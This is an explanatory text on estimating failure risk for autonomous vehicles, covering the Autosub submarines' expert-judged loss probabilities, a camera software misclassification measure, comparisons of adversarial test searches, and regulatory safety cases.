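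Autosub2, one of the Autosub series of British research submarines, was lost under the Fimbulisen ice shelf in Antarctica in 2005. Before its successor went under an Antarctic glacier, Brito, Griffiths and Challenor developed a way to estimate the risk of losing the new vehicle, described in *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments* (2010).

There were too few past losses to estimate a rate. A follow-up study, *A Bayesian Approach for Predicting Risk of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Loss*, adds that counting losses works for large numbers of identical products but hides the effect of the surroundings. If a vehicle's motor stops in open water, a ship may be able to collect it from the surface, but the same fault under an ice shelf can mean losing the vehicle.

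The researchers therefore started from the 63 faults and incidents recorded for Autosub3 by April 2007. A panel of outside experts judged how likely each fault was to cause the loss of the vehicle in four environments: open water, coastal water, sea ice and under an ice shelf. The panel had eight experts according to the 2010 paper and ten according to the follow-up. The follow-up's figure of nearly 2,000 judgments fits eight better, since eight experts judging 63 faults in four environments would make 2,016 judgments.

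The experts split into optimists and pessimists on some faults. The researchers combined their answers with a weighted average, which can hide such a split. If half the panel puts the chance of loss at 2 per cent and half at 40, an equally weighted average is 21 per cent, which nobody on the panel believes. The follow-up study shows the spread of judgments for each environment because its authors thought a single probability would give false confidence.

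To estimate how the risk grows with distance, the researchers adapted the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method from medical statistics for estimating survival over time:

$$\hat{S}(r) = \prod_{r_i < r}\left(1 - \frac{P(e_i)}{n_i}\right)$$

$\hat{S}(r)$ is the estimated chance that the vehicle survives to distance $r$. Fault $e_i$ occurred at distance $r_i$, $P(e_i)$ is the experts' probability that it would cause a loss, and $n_i$ is the number of records still at risk at that distance. This version can count a fault as a fraction of a loss, such as three-tenths, whereas the ordinary method counts every event as either a loss or no loss.

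Suppose the experts give each of two faults a 30 per cent chance of causing a loss. One occurred after 20 kilometres, when 30 records were still at risk, and lowers the estimated survival by 1 per cent. The other occurred after 100 kilometres, when five were still at risk, and lowers it by 6 per cent. The estimate for a long mission can therefore depend heavily on a few faults that occurred at long distances.

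The process supported the decisions to send Autosub3 under the Pine Island Glacier in 2009 and 2013. The vehicle evidently survived the first campaign, but that is almost no evidence that the risk estimate was accurate. If that campaign counts as one run, the formula for failure-free runs rules out only a loss rate above 95 per cent.

The estimate's main assumptions are that future faults will resemble past ones, that the experts' probabilities are about right, and that the vehicle has not changed much. The last assumption is a problem because engineers repair the faults they find and may introduce others. Critics of the earlier Autosub2 analysis also objected that it used data from only one vehicle.

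The experts' answers apply only to the conditions they had in mind. For sea ice, they assumed ice 0.3 to 2 metres thick covering half the surface, and a support ship able to break through two metres of ice at two knots. A new panel for every voyage would take too long, so the follow-up study adjusts the original answers with a Bayesian network, which is a set of linked probability tables. Each table gives the probabilities for one variable, such as how well the ship can reach the vehicle, for each combination of the factors that affect it. The network takes the ice thickness, ice cover, ship's ice class and experts' original judgments, and produces a new probability of loss for each fault. The researchers put these probabilities into the survival formula.

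Experts also fill in the network's tables, so the method applies their judgment to new cases without testing it. According to the study, the starting case must be reasonably close to the new one; judgments about open water, for example, would not suit a mission along a mid-ocean ridge. In *Risk Analysis and Decision Making for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, Chen (2023) later developed a network that predicts vehicle loss from environmental measurements and allows for more complicated links between them.

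Autosub3's logs show how often faults occurred in real missions, but the researchers had to rely on expert opinion for what would happen next. A search on a simulator can show what happens after a fault, though not how often that fault occurs. An engineer could combine the two methods by taking the faults and their frequencies from the logs, then simulating each fault thousands of times in the planned environment. Experts would still have to judge events that the simulator models badly, such as a recovery through broken ice.

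### A misclassification rate for vehicle cameras

Dong and colleagues estimated a failure rate for one component, the software that recognises objects in a vehicle's camera images. Their measure is the probability that it misclassifies an image drawn at random from actual use. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Divide the space of possible images into small cells.
2. Estimate how often actual use falls in each cell.
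3. Make small random changes within each cell and record how often the software gives the wrong answer.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its share of use and add up the results.

They first tried this on software that gave each point in a square one of two labels. They divided the square into 62,500 cells. The average error rate was 0.30 per cent when every cell counted equally and 0.49 per cent when they weighted the cells by use. Weighting raised the rate because the software made most of its mistakes near the middle of the square, where most of the points were. On another dataset, whose points were spread more evenly, weighting raised the rate only from 0.80 to 0.83 per cent.

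The 0.49 per cent estimate looks too low. The same software had an error rate of 1.8 per cent on separate test points. If those points followed the operational profile, as the method assumes for its data, their error rate is a direct estimate of the same quantity. Dong and colleagues take the gap between the test error and the cell average as a sign that the software is robust to small changes, but the gap could also come from how they label cells that contain no data. They take the software's own majority answer in each such cell as correct, so if the software is wrong about 90 per cent of a cell, they record an error rate of only 10 per cent and miss the kind of failure pocket that a search is meant to find.

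The stated uncertainty is also doubtful. The paper gives a variance of 0.000004 for the 0.49 per cent estimate and an upper confidence limit of 0.4899 per cent. Its formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate, which would give a limit of about 0.9 per cent. The printed limit is right only if the figures labelled as variances are standard deviations.

The method makes seven assumptions:

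- The data show how far apart two images with different correct labels must be.
- The data follow the operational profile.
- All images within a small enough cell have the same correct label.
- The software does better than random guessing in every cell.
- Images are spread evenly within each cell.
- The estimates of error rates and shares of use are independent of one another.
- When the engineer can test only some of the cells, the choice of cells causes most of the uncertainty.

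Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption often fails, because developers collect roughly equal numbers of images of each object so that the software learns them all, even though an inspection vehicle may see pipes all day and its docking cage only once. They suggest reweighting the images with historical data or expert knowledge, which again requires getting the operational profile from another source.

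They then applied the method to two vehicles. One was a simulated BlueROV2, a small underwater vehicle that had to recognise six objects in a tank, including a pipe and a docking cage. The other was a real wheeled robot, a Jackal, that had to recognise five kinds of traffic sign. Each underwater image contained nearly 200,000 numbers, far too many to divide into cells, so the researchers compressed each image to eight numbers and estimated the profile from these. They then tested small changes to a random selection of the images.

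This version seems to count the profile twice. If the images already follow the profile, a random selection from them contains more common scenes than rare ones, and the calculation then gives the common scenes extra weight. If two types of scene have equal variety but make up 90 and 10 per cent of use, the rarer type should contribute 10 per cent of the estimate, but double counting reduces its share to about 1 per cent. The version with cells avoids this because the cells cover the whole square evenly.

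The researchers also compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause mistakes. For the underwater vehicle, adversarial training lowered the estimated misclassification rate, but average precision on the test images fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Average precision measures both how many objects the software finds and how many of its detections are correct, and a perfect score is 1. For the ground robot, average precision fell from 0.99 to 0.80, and for one-way signs it fell from 0.99 to 0.52. Dong and colleagues warn that a drop this large may make the software less reliable overall, even if it handles small changes better.

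An error rate per image does not by itself give a failure rate per mission. At ten images a second, a 30-minute mission produces 18,000 images, and an error rate of 0.5 per cent means 90 mistakes. Most may be isolated and harmless, but successive images look alike, so mistakes may also occur in a row and keep the vehicle from detecting a pipe until it is too close. To link the two rates, the researchers use a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of component failures lead to an accident. They trace one path from a misclassified object to a vehicle that fails to keep a safe distance from it. To calculate the rate per mission, an engineer would also need a probability for every other branch.

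### Comparing the results of adversarial tests

If one search makes a vehicle fail in 30 per cent of runs and another makes a second vehicle fail in 10 per cent, the percentages alone don't show whether the second vehicle is safer or its search was worse at finding failures.

Weng and colleagues prove that no way of ordering tests is best for every possible system. If a system fails in exactly one of four scenarios, and each is equally likely to be the one that fails, any order of testing takes 2.5 runs on average to find the failure. More generally, they prove that all searches that cover the same scenarios in a different order or with different probabilities perform equally well when averaged over every possible system.

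The theorem relies on an extreme definition of a black box, in which every conceivable behaviour is equally likely, even avoiding obstacles at five metres, hitting them at six and avoiding them again at seven. Real vehicles mostly behave similarly in similar scenarios, and both genetic algorithms and boundary searches exploit this. Weng and colleagues accept that such methods can work better on particular kinds of system. Still, the theorem shows that a search method that works well on one vehicle may not work well on another.

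They illustrate this with simulated pushes on Cassie, a two-legged robot, under two different controllers. One controller was especially vulnerable to pushes from the rear left, and the other had different weak spots. A search that started with pushes from the rear left would therefore find failures quickly with the first controller and slowly with the second. Stronger pushes were not always worse. In one case a sideways push of 10 newtons toppled the robot but a push of 20 newtons didn't.

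The same problem arises when two tests use different actions. In another experiment, a simulated car had to avoid a car ahead that followed one of five strategies. The tested car failed most often against a neural network trained to cause collisions. Yet a simpler strategy, which waited in the next lane before cutting in and braking, caused some crashes that the network did not. In one case, the network cut in too early and the tested car had time to stop. A car can therefore pass the test with the highest failure rate and still fail one that seems easier.

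Weng and colleagues propose a stricter comparison. For each test, they map the safe set, which is the set of starting conditions from which the vehicle almost always stays safe. One test counts as more aggressive than another only if its safe set lies entirely inside the other's. By this standard, a car ahead that braked constantly was a more aggressive test than one that held a steady speed. The waiting strategy and the neural network could not be ranked, because each made some starting conditions unsafe that the other left safe. For one version of the tested car, only 57 per cent of the conditions in either safe set were in both.

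This comparison gives an engineer more information than two failure counts, but mapping the safe sets takes many runs and becomes impractical when there are many conditions. The maps also leave out how often each starting condition occurs, so they can't replace a failure rate.

To compare two vehicles fairly, an engineer could run both on the same random sample of scenarios, use the same definition of failure and weight the results by the same operational profile. The engineer could then search each vehicle separately for weaknesses the sample missed. Replaying only the failures found on one vehicle would favour the other, as in the comparison of ANYmal's navigation algorithms.

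### Evidence for an official decision

Regulators in some industries ask for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. The UK requires one for nuclear energy. Dong and colleagues built their method to provide evidence for such a case, in which the failure rate is one claim among many. A list of failures from a search could support a different claim, that the developers looked hard for problems and dealt with those they found.

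The safety case also needs a target, and Dong and colleagues describe several principles that regulators use to set one. British law requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, and French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. For underwater inspection, they suggest matching human divers and remote operators, but found too little data on how often these people fail. They also concluded that existing safety standards could not be applied to systems that use machine learning.

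They accept simulation as part of the evidence if developers can justify its accuracy, cover enough scenarios and do at least some real-world testing. The UK Ministry of Defence partly funded the work, but the paper states that it does not represent the ministry's views or policy.

The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapon systems, Directive 3000.09, calls for realistic testing during development and under operational conditions. It also requires these systems to work as expected against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. Tests drawn from an operational profile suit the first requirement, and adversarial searches limited to realistic countermeasures suit the second.
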